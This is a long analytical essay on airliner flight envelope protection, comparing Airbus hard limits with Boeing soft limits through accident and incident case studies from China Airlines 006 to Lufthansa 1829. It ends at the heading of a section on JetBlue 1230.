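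Rogers thought that a light aircraft might tolerate even more than 3.75 g. An A320 with a take-off weight of 169,750 pounds must carry 2.5 times that weight, plus the 50% safety factor, or about 636,600 pounds in all. If it has burned fuel and now weighs 130,000 pounds, the same total load corresponds to

636,600 / 130,000 = 4.9 g.

Rogers acknowledged that this was a basic calculation. Airbus's engineering chief, Alain Garcia, told him that no engineering analysis supported the 4.9 g figure. One problem is that some parts, such as the engines, do not get lighter as the aircraft burns fuel. At 4.9 g, an engine pulls on its mountings almost twice as hard as at 2.5 g.

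Lauber also objected that pilots would need training to use an override button, and that Airbus had no data on which to base that training (Evans, 1999, *Safety in Avionics*, Aviation Today). This is a serious difficulty, because pilots would have to judge within seconds whether the extra risk was worth taking.

The F-16 fighter shows that a hard limit and an override can coexist. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022), a talk by the test pilot Terry Lutz, describes an early F-16 that got stuck in a deep stall during testing. The pilot could not recover with the normal controls and had to use a parachute fitted for the tests. The flight data later showed that moving the stick back and forth had given him slight control over the nose. The engineers added a switch that gave the pilot direct and greater control of the tail. Instructors could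 then put the aircraft into a deep stall in flight and have pilots practise recovering with the switch. Airlines cannot practise this in an aircraft, and a simulator may not reproduce such extreme motion accurately.

Rogers's button would have given airliners a similar combination. He also proposed a limit that varied with weight, speed and balance, which would make some of the unused strength available without requiring a decision from the pilot.

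### The dive of China Airlines flight 006

Rogers's main real-world example was the 1985 dive of a China Airlines Boeing 747SP. After one of its right-hand engines lost power, the other three pushed the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot held the wings level with the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll. The speed fell until the ailerons could no longer keep the wings level. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft rolled past 60 degrees and dived.

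The 5 g recovery tore away the left elevator, three-quarters of the right elevator and more than 30 feet of the horizontal stabiliser, the fixed part of the tailplane. It also damaged the wings and landing gear. The crew still climbed back to 27,000 feet before diverting. Evans called the outcome a triumph of rugged Boeing design.

The airliner survived twice its design load in this recovery, but it is less certain that the crew needed to pull that hard. If the aircraft had been diving vertically at 490 knots, an extreme case, the formula for height loss gives about 4,700 feet at 5 g and 10,900 feet at 2.5 g. The gentler recovery would have used roughly 6,000 feet more. The crew levelled off about 9,000 feet above the ocean, so they might have survived within the 2.5 g limit, though speed gained in a longer recovery would have reduced the margin. Over mountains, the extra 6,000 feet of descent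 could have been fatal.

The crew also had none of the protection that Boeing and Airbus later introduced. Lauber pointed to Airbus's low-speed protection. The 777 responds more directly to the loss of an engine, with what Bartley calls thrust asymmetry compensation. When the thrust of its two engines differs by more than about 10% of the rated value, the computers apply rudder to stop the aircraft from yawing. The 747's autopilot had been correcting with aileron alone.

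A bank limit might also have prevented the dive, but only if it had acted before the aircraft became too slow. A limit works through the same control surfaces that the pilot uses, and by the time the autopilot disengaged, the ailerons could provide little more roll control. The case therefore supports early protection against low speed and uneven thrust more than it supports either side's position on 2.5 g.

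### Escaping from terrain in an A330 and a 777

In 1999, Rogers, Lutz and a third pilot compared the two designs by flying an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle through simulated escapes from high ground. Many airlines wanted one procedure for all their aircraft, in which the pilot raised the nose at about 3 degrees per second. Airbus recommended pulling the stick fully back, but Rogers found that no US airline with Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft taught this, because none thought it prudent.

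Airbus's recommendation worked better in the A330. Full back stick raised the nose at about 6 degrees per second, and the aircraft spent 5.3 seconds below the height at which the escape began, compared with 7.8 seconds with the gentler pull. By the time an aircraft flown with the gentler pull regained that height, one flown with full back stick would have been 115 feet higher.

In the 777, the crew apply maximum thrust, retract the speed brakes themselves and raise the nose to about 20 degrees, staying below the angle of attack that triggers the stick shaker. The team found that pulling up aggressively to 17.5 degrees generally worked better than following the procedure of raising the nose at 3 degrees per second. The pilots could make abrupt movements without fear of stalling or overstressing the aircraft, so soft limits also gave them some of the confidence that Airbus attributed to hard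 limits.

When the pilots made a fixed, planned input, soft limits gave no clear advantage over hard limits. When they had to adjust their inputs to reach a target, they did so sooner and more consistently in the A330. The 777 allowed faster pitching and higher loads, which shortened the time spent below the starting height but did not necessarily reduce the height lost.

These results came from a team that preferred soft limits, which makes the A330's good performance more convincing. Rogers described the preference as a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of an emergency that the designers had not foreseen. The test conditions may also have favoured the 777, because the pilots were experienced testers who knew when each manoeuvre would begin. A surprised airline crew would probably find it harder to hold the best angle by hand.

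The 1995 crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, shows the possible consequences of that difficulty. The crew of the Boeing 757 responded to a terrain warning but left the speed brakes extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Investigators calculated that the 757 could have been 300 feet above the point of impact if the crew had promptly retracted the speed brakes and held the nose at exactly the angle that triggers the stick shaker. An A320 or A330 would have retracted the brakes automatically and held its maximum angle while the pilot kept the stick fully back. Rogers named Cali as a crash that fly-by-wire might have prevented and urged Boeing to add automatic speed-brake retraction to the 777.

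### Asiana 214 and the dormant autothrottle

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, and the aircraft had no fault that explained the crash.

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the crew unintentionally turned off automatic speed control. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. Instead, the autopilot began to climb towards 3,000 feet, the altitude the crew had set in case they had to abandon the landing. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

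Moving the levers put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which its motors disengage, thrust stays wherever the pilot puts the levers, and wake-up does not operate. The display showed HOLD in green, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.

The crew then nearly restored automatic speed control without meaning to. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* explains that, with the autopilot off, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors, the displays that show them where to steer, had been off at the same time. The pilots turned each one off, but switched the first back on before turning off the second.

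The aircraft passed 500 feet at the correct speed, 137 knots, but was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the 700 or so needed. The engines were still at idle.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 35 | Speed falls below 137 knots, near 500 feet |
| 11 | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 7 | Pilot monitoring advances the thrust levers, at about 90 feet and 110 knots |
| 4 | Stick shaker operates |
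| 3 | Speed reaches 103 knots |
| 1.5 | Crew call for a go-around |

*Asiana 214*, from Aviation International News (AIN), gives the time of the low-speed alert and puts the start of the stick shaker at about seven seconds before impact, while AIN (2014) puts it at four. On either timing, the aircraft was already too low and slow to climb away when the shaker started. The shaker warns of a stall, but the crew needed a much earlier warning about height and thrust.

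The column should have given an earlier clue. The pilot flying did not trim below 170 knots, so he must have been pulling harder and harder as the aircraft slowed towards 103. Boeing had promoted this kind of physical cue, but it did not make him check his speed. The runway lights had also shown that the aircraft was too low, but nobody acted in time. Fatigue and a high workload probably made all these cues less effective.

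The autothrottle's wake-up function would probably have prevented the crash if it had been available. The reference landing speed was 132 knots, so the wake-up threshold was 124 knots. The aircraft slowed by about 1 knot per second below 500 feet, so the autothrottle would have switched on roughly 20 seconds before impact. Cox, who worked on the NTSB's investigation, writes that it would have brought the aircraft back to 137 knots.

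It is less clear that Airbus's alpha floor would have saved the flight. Landing rules set the reference speed at no less than 1.23 times the stalling speed, so this aircraft's stalling speed was at most about 107 knots. If a similar function used the 7.6% margin above stalling speed that the FAA considered for the A320's take-off, it would have applied full thrust at about 115 knots. The aircraft slowed to that speed around 12 seconds before impact, at roughly 150 feet, so alpha floor would have acted five seconds before the crew did. If the stalling speed was lower, the aircraft might first have descended below 100 feet, where alpha floor is inhibited. But the function also responds to how quickly the angle of attack is increasing, which could have triggered it earlier. The hard limit on angle of attack would have prevented a stall, but it could not have added the thrust the aircraft needed.

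Boeing created HOLD to give pilots more control. On older aircraft, a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust briefly had to disconnect the autothrottle. On the 777, moving the levers is enough. Moving them therefore counted as a decision to take over thrust, but this pilot did not know he had made one. An NTSB investigator told the Flight Safety Foundation that the pilot believed wake-up would maintain a minimum safe speed.

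Many other 777 pilots shared this belief. Cox found that Boeing's manual was unclear, the airline's training slides did not mention the exception, and simulator sessions showed wake-up only in situations where it worked. One Asiana instructor had run into the problem several times and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying, but nobody added it to the airline's manuals. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the design. The US warning came from tests of the 787, which had the same gap.

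The NTSB listed the complexity of these systems, and their poor description in manuals and training, as contributing causes. The main causes it found were the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of speed control, poor monitoring and a late go-around. Boeing emphasised the pilots' actions. The two accounts are compatible, because the crew had 28 seconds to correct the falling speed but needed to only because an automatic safeguard was off without their knowledge. The NTSB recommended training that shows pilots when the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection.

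Airbus's protections had a similar gap. In 1994, an A330 on a test flight at Toulouse climbed steeply with one engine at idle. After the autopilot began to level off at a selected altitude, the speed fell, and the aircraft stalled too low to recover and crashed. Lutz says Airbus had not realised that the autopilot mode for levelling off lacked angle-of-attack protection.

### Air India 171 and the fuel switches

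Envelope protection does not cover every control that can bring down an aircraft. On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, lost thrust from both engines seconds after leaving Ahmedabad and crashed, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reported a month later that the two fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" about one second apart. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The switches returned to "run" about ten seconds later, but the engines did not recover in time. The preliminary report did not assign a cause. An interlock could prevent the crew from cutting off the second engine at low height, when losing both is almost certain to be fatal. However, crews may need to cut off fuel to a burning engine at once, and the procedure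 for a double engine failure requires moving both switches to "cutoff" and back to "run" to attempt a restart. If the interlock applied only when one engine was already shut down and the other was running normally, crews could still follow the restart procedure. But it would depend on sensors to identify a healthy engine, and a wrong reading could stop the crew from shutting down an engine that was on fire.

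## US Airways 1549: a hard limit during a ditching

Sixteen years before the Air India crash, an Airbus A320 also lost thrust from both engines soon after take-off, and everyone on board survived. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 left LaGuardia Airport in New York with 155 people on board and hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. Each engine took in at least two birds weighing about eight pounds apiece. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, glided to the Hudson River and landed on the water three and a half minutes later. In the last two seconds he held his sidestick fully back, but the nose dropped slightly instead of rising.

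The main evidence is the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The investigators first examined whether the crew needed to ditch. In simulators, pilots who turned for an airport immediately after the bird strike landed safely in 8 of 15 attempts. In one further attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to account for the time the crew needed to understand the problem and decide, and did not land safely. The NTSB concluded that ditching in the river gave the best chance of survival.

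### Why the protections still worked

A double engine failure can take an A320 out of normal law, because the engines drive the main generators and two of the three hydraulic systems. On flight 1549, however, the damaged engines kept turning. All three hydraulic systems stayed under pressure, although the airline's checklist was based on the assumption that only one would.

Electrical power was less secure. An engine's generator needs the engine's core to turn at no less than about 54% of its rated speed. The left engine's core was still at about 83% when the first officer switched the engine off to attempt a restart, 76 seconds before touchdown. Ten seconds later its speed had fallen to 39%, and the restart failed. So for the last minute, both engines were probably turning too slowly to supply electricity.

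The aircraft still had electrical power because Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail with its own generator, about ten seconds after hitting the birds. The crew never got as far as this step in the checklist. The NTSB concluded that without the unit the aircraft would have dropped out of normal law and lost its hard protection against a stall. Sullenberger may have started it for other reasons. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account of the accident, he knew the unit could supply air for restarting an engine and electricity for other systems.

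Alpha floor, the function that commands full thrust at low speed, was no use without working engines, so only the limit on angle of attack could still help.

### The last 150 feet

Sullenberger called for flaps at about 270 feet and chose the second setting. The lowest speed an A320 pilot should then select was about 145 knots. He later told investigators he thought he had stayed safely above it, but he flew the last 200 feet 15 to 19 knots below it. The NTSB attributed this partly to stress and extreme workload.

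The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts take priority over it. Fifteen of those alerts sounded during the final descent, and the crew never heard the speed warning. The sidestick gave no physical cue either. A Boeing 777's column would have become heavy and then shaken, although a pilot can miss those cues too, as happened on Asiana 214.

At about 150 feet, the aircraft had slowed enough to enter alpha protection. With the flaps in this position, the protection began at an angle of attack of 14.5 degrees, and alpha max was 17.5 degrees.

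| Seconds before touchdown | Height | Sidestick (fully back is 16 degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 100 feet | Gradual pull begins |
| 6 | | Eases from 5 to 3 degrees |
| 5 | | Returns to 7 degrees |
| 4 | About 50 feet | Moves back more sharply |
| 2 | About 25 feet | Reaches the stop and stays there |

According to the NTSB's performance study, which pilots quote in the forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* (2017), the nose rose from 9.5 to 11 degrees above the horizon during these seconds and then returned to 9.5. The aircraft hit the water at 125 knots with an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees.

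One pilot in the thread says the lowest selectable speed is about 1.23 times the stalling speed. On that basis, the aircraft would have stalled at roughly 118 knots, 7 knots below its speed at touchdown. Alpha protection let Sullenberger pull fully back safely at this speed. In an older airliner, doing so would probably have stalled the wing and dropped the aircraft onto the river.

### The damping term

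Under the basic rule for alpha protection, full back stick commands alpha max. Sullenberger did not get alpha max because the computers also apply a correction to damp an oscillation called the phugoid. An aircraft that holds a constant angle of attack tends to descend and speed up, gain lift from the extra speed, and then climb until it slows and starts to sink again. A control law that holds the angle of attack constant does not stop this cycle.

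The forum user Ashling (2011), in *A320 and the Miracle on the Hudson*, reproduced Airbus's explanation to the NTSB. When the speed is falling or the nose is rising, the computers command a smaller angle of attack than the pilot has asked for. In simplified form,

commanded angle = angle set by the stick − damping.

As Sullenberger flared, the speed was falling and the nose was rising, so both conditions reduced the command.

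With the stick fully back and no damping, the flight computers would have commanded an angle of attack of 17.5 degrees. The actual angle was about 3.5 degrees lower. It was also below alpha prot, the angle commanded when the stick is released, which had risen to 15.5 degrees by then. Delay may explain some of the gap, since the stick had been at its stop for only two seconds, but delay alone would not explain why the nose came down.

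Airbus's simulation of the last 300 feet of the descent confirmed that the aircraft was in alpha protection from 150 feet to the water and that the computers weakened the captain's nose-up commands below 100 feet. By Airbus's standard, the system had worked as designed.

### A harder impact than the tests assumed

Airbus had based its ditching certification on tests with scale models of similar aircraft. The certification assumed working engines. The NTSB compared the certification figures with those from the accident.

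| | Certification | Flight 1549 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 145,505 pounds | 151,017 pounds |
| Airspeed | 118 knots | 125 knots |
| Pitch | 11 degrees | 9.5 degrees |
| Descent angle | 1 degree | 3.5 degrees |
| Descent rate | 3.5 feet per second | 12.5 feet per second |
| Highest water pressure on the fuselage | 10.9 psi | 22.6 psi |

The energy of the vertical motion increases with the square of the descent rate, so for a given weight it was almost 13 times what the certification assumed. The underside of the rear fuselage collapsed, and the lower third of the bulkhead at the back of the cabin tore away. A beam came through the floor and made a deep cut in a flight attendant's leg. She and four passengers were seriously injured.

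Water poured into the back of the cabin and made the rear exits and their slide-rafts unusable. Many passengers had to stand on the wings, and within two minutes some were up to their waists in 41°F water. Ferries happened to be close by, and rescuers had everyone off within about 20 minutes. The NTSB thought some people would probably have drowned if the boats had been further away. Even a slightly softer landing could therefore have mattered a great deal on a more remote stretch of water.

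### Did the protection help or hurt?

Several writers gave the aircraft much of the credit. *Anatomy of a Miracle* called the A320 "an unsung hero", and AVweb's *Saint Sully* said Airbus deserved some credit. Airbus argued that alpha protection let the crew concentrate on other things, while pilots of a conventional aircraft would have had to fly in and out of the stick shaker's stall warning. Ashling added that a stall would have been catastrophic and that the aircraft had too little energy for a proper flare anyway.

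The critics accept the limit at alpha max but object to the damping below it. Alpha max already includes a margin below the stall, they argue, and an aircraft about to touch the water has no time to begin an oscillation. The second point is convincing. A textbook estimate of the phugoid's period is

T = π√2 × V / g,

which gives about 29 seconds at 125 knots. Sullenberger's whole pull lasted seven. Ashling's reply was that pilots easily overcontrol near the stall, so the computers need to soften an abrupt pull. That may be a good reason to slow the response, but Airbus justified this term by the need to stabilise the flight path.

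A rough calculation suggests how much the unused margin could have slowed the descent. At 125 knots, a wing that stalls at 118 can lift at most (125 / 118)², or about 1.12, times the aircraft's weight. Alpha max is slightly below the stall, so the captain might have gained another 0.1 g. Over the last two seconds, that would have reduced the descent rate by about 6 feet per second if the extra lift had appeared at once, or by 3 if it had built up steadily. The aircraft would then have hit the water at 6 to 9 feet per second. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* includes a pilot's guess of about 10.

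None of these figures is as low as 3.5 feet per second, but slowing the descent by even 3 feet per second would have removed more than 40% of the vertical energy. The damping probably made the impact harder, but it is much less clear whether the fuselage would have stayed watertight without it.

Using the whole margin was also risky. Pitch is roughly the angle of attack minus the descent angle, so at an angle of attack of 17.5 degrees the nose would have been about 14 degrees above the horizon, and higher as the descent became shallower. Airbus expected major structural damage at a pitch of more than about 15 degrees. Another two degrees of pitch would have helped, but the full amount that Sullenberger commanded could have damaged the aircraft in a different way.

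### What the evidence can settle

Airbus declined to rerun the simulation without the damping and said the result would be "pure speculation". The aircraft had been in alpha protection for about 67 seconds in total since the bird strike, so the damping might already have altered its path and the crew's handling. This is a fair objection to removing the damping from the whole flight. But Airbus could have started the simulation from the recorded conditions at 100 feet and removed the damping only from that point, which would have answered the critics' question. The French accident investigators said it was "not certain" that the aircraft could have met all the recommended values even without the damping.

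What would have happened with no hard limit at all is even harder to judge. The same stick movement would probably have caused a stall, but Sullenberger might not have moved the stick that way in an aircraft that could stall. One critic argued that an earlier stall warning would have prompted him to ease the stick forward and save speed for the flare. A defender of the limit pointed to the Boeing 777 that lost thrust just before landing at Heathrow in 2008, set off its stall warning and hit the ground at about 1,400 feet per minute, almost twice the rate of flight 1549. The two aircraft differed in size, height and time available, so the comparison is suggestive but cannot isolate the effect of the limit.

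The evidence on speed is much better. At 145 knots the wing could have produced about 35% more lift than at 125, and the aircraft could have flared without entering alpha protection. The NTSB also had pilots attempt the ditching in a simulator, aiming for a descent angle of half a degree. In 11 of 12 usable attempts they came down at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees, even though they expected the ditching. The exception was an Airbus test pilot, who approached fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the speed fall until the aircraft settled onto the water.

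### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB named the bird strike as the probable cause. It listed three contributors to the fuselage damage: the FAA had approved the ditching certification without checking whether pilots could achieve the assumed values with no thrust, the industry gave crews too little training in ditching, and the overloaded captain struggled to hold his intended speed. It did not list the control law, though elsewhere it acknowledged that the damping could make a flare harder.

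The investigators wrote that the aircraft gave "maximum performance for the weight and configuration at that time", but also reported 3.5 degrees of unused margin. Both statements can be true only if "maximum performance" means the most the software would allow. The FAA wrote more bluntly that alpha protection "inhibited the flare".

A similar case occurred in 2001, when an Iberia A320 landed heavily at Bilbao after alpha protection, triggered by gusts and wind shear, stopped the crew from raising the nose. Pilots in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* say that Airbus changed the control laws afterwards. Yet in 2009 Airbus still did not teach pilots that the protection could weaken their nose-up commands. US Airways taught its pilots about angle-of-attack protection in the classroom and demonstrated it in the simulator, so they could know that full back stick was safe without knowing that the nose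 might not rise as far as they commanded.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA require airlines flying Airbus aircraft to teach this in ground school, but it did not ask Airbus to reduce the damping near the surface. The training should help pilots understand why they need to keep their speed up before a flare. In *Habsheim*, another forum thread, a pilot wrote that flying too slowly limits pitch control more than a pilot might expect from a conventional aircraft. But a pilot who is already too slow at 100 feet has no practical way to switch the damping off.

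## When the computers act on false data: Qantas 72, Lufthansa 1829 and JetBlue 1230

On flight 1549 the flight computers had a good measurement of the angle of attack, and the dispute is about how they used it. When the measurement is false, a hard limit can override the pilot's commands to avoid a stall that isn't happening. This happened to a Qantas A330 in 2008 and a Lufthansa A321 in 2014. On a JetBlue A320 in 2025, the nose dropped because a flight control computer malfunctioned, and no envelope limit was involved.

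### Qantas 72 and the 1.2-second memory

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The A330 had three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight computers with airspeed, angle of attack, attitude and other data. One of them began sending brief false values, or spikes, and two minutes later the nose dropped. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the computers' nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling.

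The nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. A milder pitch-down followed 2 minutes and 41 seconds later, and the aircraft lost another 400 feet. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 people seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

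The flight computers received three angle-of-attack values, one from each unit, and processed them in this way:

1. They compared the three values with one another.
2. If all three agreed, they used the average of values 1 and 2.
3. If value 1 or value 2 differed sharply from the other two, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead.

A single short spike did no harm because it ended before the computers went back to live data. But a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the remembered value expired, could enter the average. Suppose sensors 2 and 3 both correctly read 2 degrees throughout, while sensor 1 spiked to 50 (both figures are invented). The average of values 1 and 2 would be 26 degrees, far beyond the stall angle, and the computers would lower the nose.

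The middle of the three values would have been 2 degrees. The Boeing 777 uses the middle value for critical inputs, and the same rule on the A330 would have discarded the spikes. Averaging does help when the air arrives slightly from one side, because sensors on opposite sides of the nose then make opposite errors that cancel out. Airbus had also added the remembered value to keep bad data out, and it worked very well against isolated spikes. But the faulty unit produced spikes for minutes, which gave two of them many chances to occur 1.2 seconds apart.

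The unit's own checks flagged its attitude data as invalid, but it sent out the false angles of attack as valid. The ATSB found that the unit's processor had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. The investigators never established what triggered this. They considered software faults, interference and a high-energy particle striking a chip, but had too little evidence to confirm or rule out a particle strike.

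### How rare the failure was

The ATSB knew of three cases of the data fault in more than 128 million hours of the unit's operation. Flight 72 was the only case in which the aircraft pitched down, in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The ATSB classed the event as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" and judged a worse outcome very unlikely. It found the rate acceptable under the certification rules, which generally allow a hazardous failure about once in 10 million flight hours.

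A single event gives only a rough estimate of a rate. If the true rate had been one in 6 million hours, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing no more than one case in 28 million hours. The flaw may have met the standard, but the fleet's record is not enough to prove it. Airbus also missed the flaw in its reviews, safety assessment and tests in 1991 and 1992, because nobody had fully considered frequent spikes from one unit.

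An override would have done little for the people hurt in the first pitch-down, because the command ended before most pilots could have reacted. Switching off the faulty unit might have helped more. The crew had two minutes to do this before the first pitch-down and almost three more before the second, but they were dealing with a stream of mostly false warnings and had no procedure for this fault.

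Eight days later, Airbus told crews who saw a particular fault message to switch off the air data part of the unit and then the inertial part (ATSB 2011). In December the fault appeared on another Qantas A330, which did not pitch down. Airbus then told crews to turn the unit's rotary selector to "off" as well, to make sure other systems could not use its data.

Airbus fixed the problem permanently with new software. The computers still averaged values 1 and 2, but Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory and added checks for values that disagreed or oscillated. If a unit fails these checks, the computers now exclude it for the rest of the flight. Qantas had installed the first version on all its A330s by November 2009.

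### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors

The redesign protected the A330 against one bad unit, but Lufthansa flight 1829 had two bad sensors. The flight, an A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao for Munich in the rain on 5 November 2014. Its angle-of-attack sensors were small vanes that turned with the airflow. According to BFU (2015), an interim report by Germany's accident investigators, two of them froze in place at about 19,500 feet, sensor 1 at 4.2 degrees and sensor 2 at 4.6, while sensor 3 kept working.

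The stall protection did not activate for several minutes, because the frozen readings were below alpha prot, the angle at which it begins. But alpha prot falls as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) rises, since a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high Mach numbers. When the climbing aircraft reached Mach 0.675, alpha prot was 4.2 degrees and, according to Airbus's analysis, the computers were using an angle of 4.5 degrees.

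The captain noticed the strip that marks alpha prot moving up the airspeed scale unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb so the aircraft would speed up, which is sensible if an aircraft is too slow. But the extra speed raised the Mach number, which lowered alpha prot even further.

The co-pilot then disconnected the autopilot. With the autopilot off, the protection begins when the angle of attack reaches alpha prot instead of one degree above it, so the computers immediately lowered the nose. In a real approach to a stall, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack and the command ends. Here the command continued because the readings were frozen and could not fall.

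The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back over 15 seconds. The nose still dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the captain took over and pulled the sidestick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below where the descent began.

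### How the vote rejected the working sensor

The A321's elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, compare each angle-of-attack value with the average of all three. If one value is too far from the average, they reject the air data unit that supplied it. As long as units 1 and 2 pass, the ELACs use only those two units' values to control the aircraft.

The true angle of attack during the descent can be estimated from the other data. The nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon, and a descent of 4,000 feet per minute at that speed puts the flight path about 5.5 degrees below it. The angle of attack is the difference, about 2 degrees. If sensor 3 read 2 degrees, the average of the three sensors was 3.6 degrees.

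| Sensor | Reading | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, frozen | 4.2° | 0.6° |
| 2, frozen | 4.6° | 1.0° |
| 3, working | about 2.0° | 1.6° |

Under any threshold between 1.0 and 1.6 degrees, the computers would reject the correct value and keep both false ones. They rejected unit 3 about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. This rejection did not start the descent, because the computers were already using only sensors 1 and 2. The vote had failed earlier, when it accepted two frozen sensors because they agreed with each other.

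Taking the middle value would have protected Qantas 72, but it would not have worked here because the middle of the three readings, 4.2 degrees, was also false.

The earlier figure of 3 errors in 10,000 for a two-out-of-three vote assumed that the sensors fail independently. If one sensor failure in ten instead came from a shared cause, such as ice, that disables at least two sensors together, the vote would be wrong about 12 times in 10,000. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same make, exposed to the same rain and cold, might not reduce the error rate much. Three sensors were still better than the single one that MCAS used on the 737 MAX.

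Voting also takes no account of how the readings change over time. The two vanes gave constant readings while the aircraft climbed, turned and dived, when readings from working vanes would have changed. Airbus later added software to monitor for this.

### Why full back stick might not have been enough

The formula for alpha protection shows how close the crew came to losing control of the nose. To stop the nose from dropping, the pilot has to command at least the angle that the computers are reading. With *s* again as the fraction of the stick's backward travel, this requires

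alpha prot + *s* × (alpha max − alpha prot) = 4.5.

When the autopilot disconnected, alpha prot was 4.2 degrees and alpha max 5.8, so

*s* = (4.5 − 4.2) / (5.8 − 4.2) = 0.19.

About a fifth of the stick's travel would have been enough at that moment. The formula leaves out damping and delay, and the aircraft was speeding up, which may explain why the co-pilot's stronger pull failed to stop the descent. By the time the aircraft was level at 27,000 feet, it was flying at Mach 0.79, and the captain had to hold the stick two-thirds of the way back.

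If the gap between the two thresholds was still 1.6 degrees, alpha prot had fallen to about 3.4 and alpha max to about 5.0. If alpha max had fallen another half a degree, it would have reached the frozen reading. Below that, even full back stick would have commanded an angle smaller than the frozen reading, and the nose would have kept dropping. The aircraft would have gained speed in the descent, which could have lowered alpha max further.

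EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, described the same danger in *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015). It warned that in the worst case the crew could not stop the nose-down command with the sidestick, "even in the full backward position", and that this could result in loss of control.

Slowing down should have helped, because a lower Mach number raises alpha prot. But the airspeed display showed the aircraft already close to its minimum speed, so a crew would need to understand the fault to try it.

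### Fifty-five minutes to the right switch

The crew checked their airspeed against the expected values for their pitch and power and found it correct. They found no procedure in their handbook that fitted. Resetting the two flight augmentation computers one after the other changed nothing.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:03:52 | Co-pilot disconnects the autopilot, and the nose drops |
| 08:05:20 | Aircraft is stable at 27,000 feet with the stick held back |
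| 08:11 | Aircraft automatically transmits its angle-of-attack values to the airline's technicians |
| 08:24 | Crew message the technicians for help |
| 08:36 | Crew switch off air data unit 3, see no change, and switch it on again |
| 08:52 | Technicians suggest that sensors 1 and 2 may have frozen |
| 08:59 | Crew switch off unit 2, and the sidestick no longer needs a constant pull |

The attempt at 08:36 shut off the only unit with a working sensor. An onboard fault message had named sensor 3, whose readings differed from the others', and the technicians had suggested switching off its unit if necessary. The disagreement that had made the vote fail also misled the people looking for the fault at first.

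Switching off unit 2 worked because the ELACs had already rejected unit 3. That left only one accepted unit and nothing to compare it with, so the ELACs changed to alternate law, which removed the hard limit. The autopilot and automatic trim also became available again. The crew spent much of the remaining flight working out how the systems would behave on landing.

The captain stopped the descent by pulling back on the stick, long before anyone found the right switch. The frozen sensors also started moving again when the aircraft descended towards Munich, so the crew might have landed safely without switching anything off. But for almost an hour, only the last third of the stick's travel kept the computers from lowering the nose again. If that margin had run out at 27,000 feet, an aircraft descending at 4,000 feet per minute would have reached sea level in under seven minutes. The crew and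 the technicians took 35 minutes after the first message to find the answer.

A written procedure removes most of that delay. On 8 December 2014, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if the protection activated wrongly. EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day with an emergency directive, and airlines had to inform their crews before the next flight. Similar instructions applied to the A330 and A340.

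### New sensors and better monitoring

Regulators had seen a similar case before. According to EASA's *EAD 2012-0264-E* (2012), all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 had stuck during a climb, and alpha protection activated when the Mach number increased. The sensors' conical mounting plates were the suspected cause, and EASA ordered airlines to replace them with flat ones. However, alpha protection would still act on the sensors' readings if they stuck for another reason.

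After the Lufthansa flight, the manufacturer examined all three vanes and found no damage or dirt that would explain the blockage. EASA still concluded that sensors from certain makers seemed more vulnerable to harsh weather than a newer type that the French company Thales had designed to cope better with heavy rain. In May 2015 it gave airlines 7 months to replace the affected sensors on the A318 and A321, and 22 months on the A319 and A320. For the make fitted to the Lufthansa aircraft, airlines had to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors but could keep an old one in the standby position. Using two makes of sensor may make it less likely that all three freeze together, although EASA did not give this as a reason.

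In 2016 the FAA also required new ELAC software that could better detect blocked sensors, including several at once. After more reports of multiple blockages, European regulators ordered a further upgrade, and the FAA later followed with its own rule. These checks directly address the weakness in the vote, but they have to distinguish a stuck vane from a steady one. Frozen sensors can also prevent the protection from acting in a real stall, as happened on XL Airways flight 888T near Perpignan in 2008.

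### JetBlue 1230: a computer malfunction

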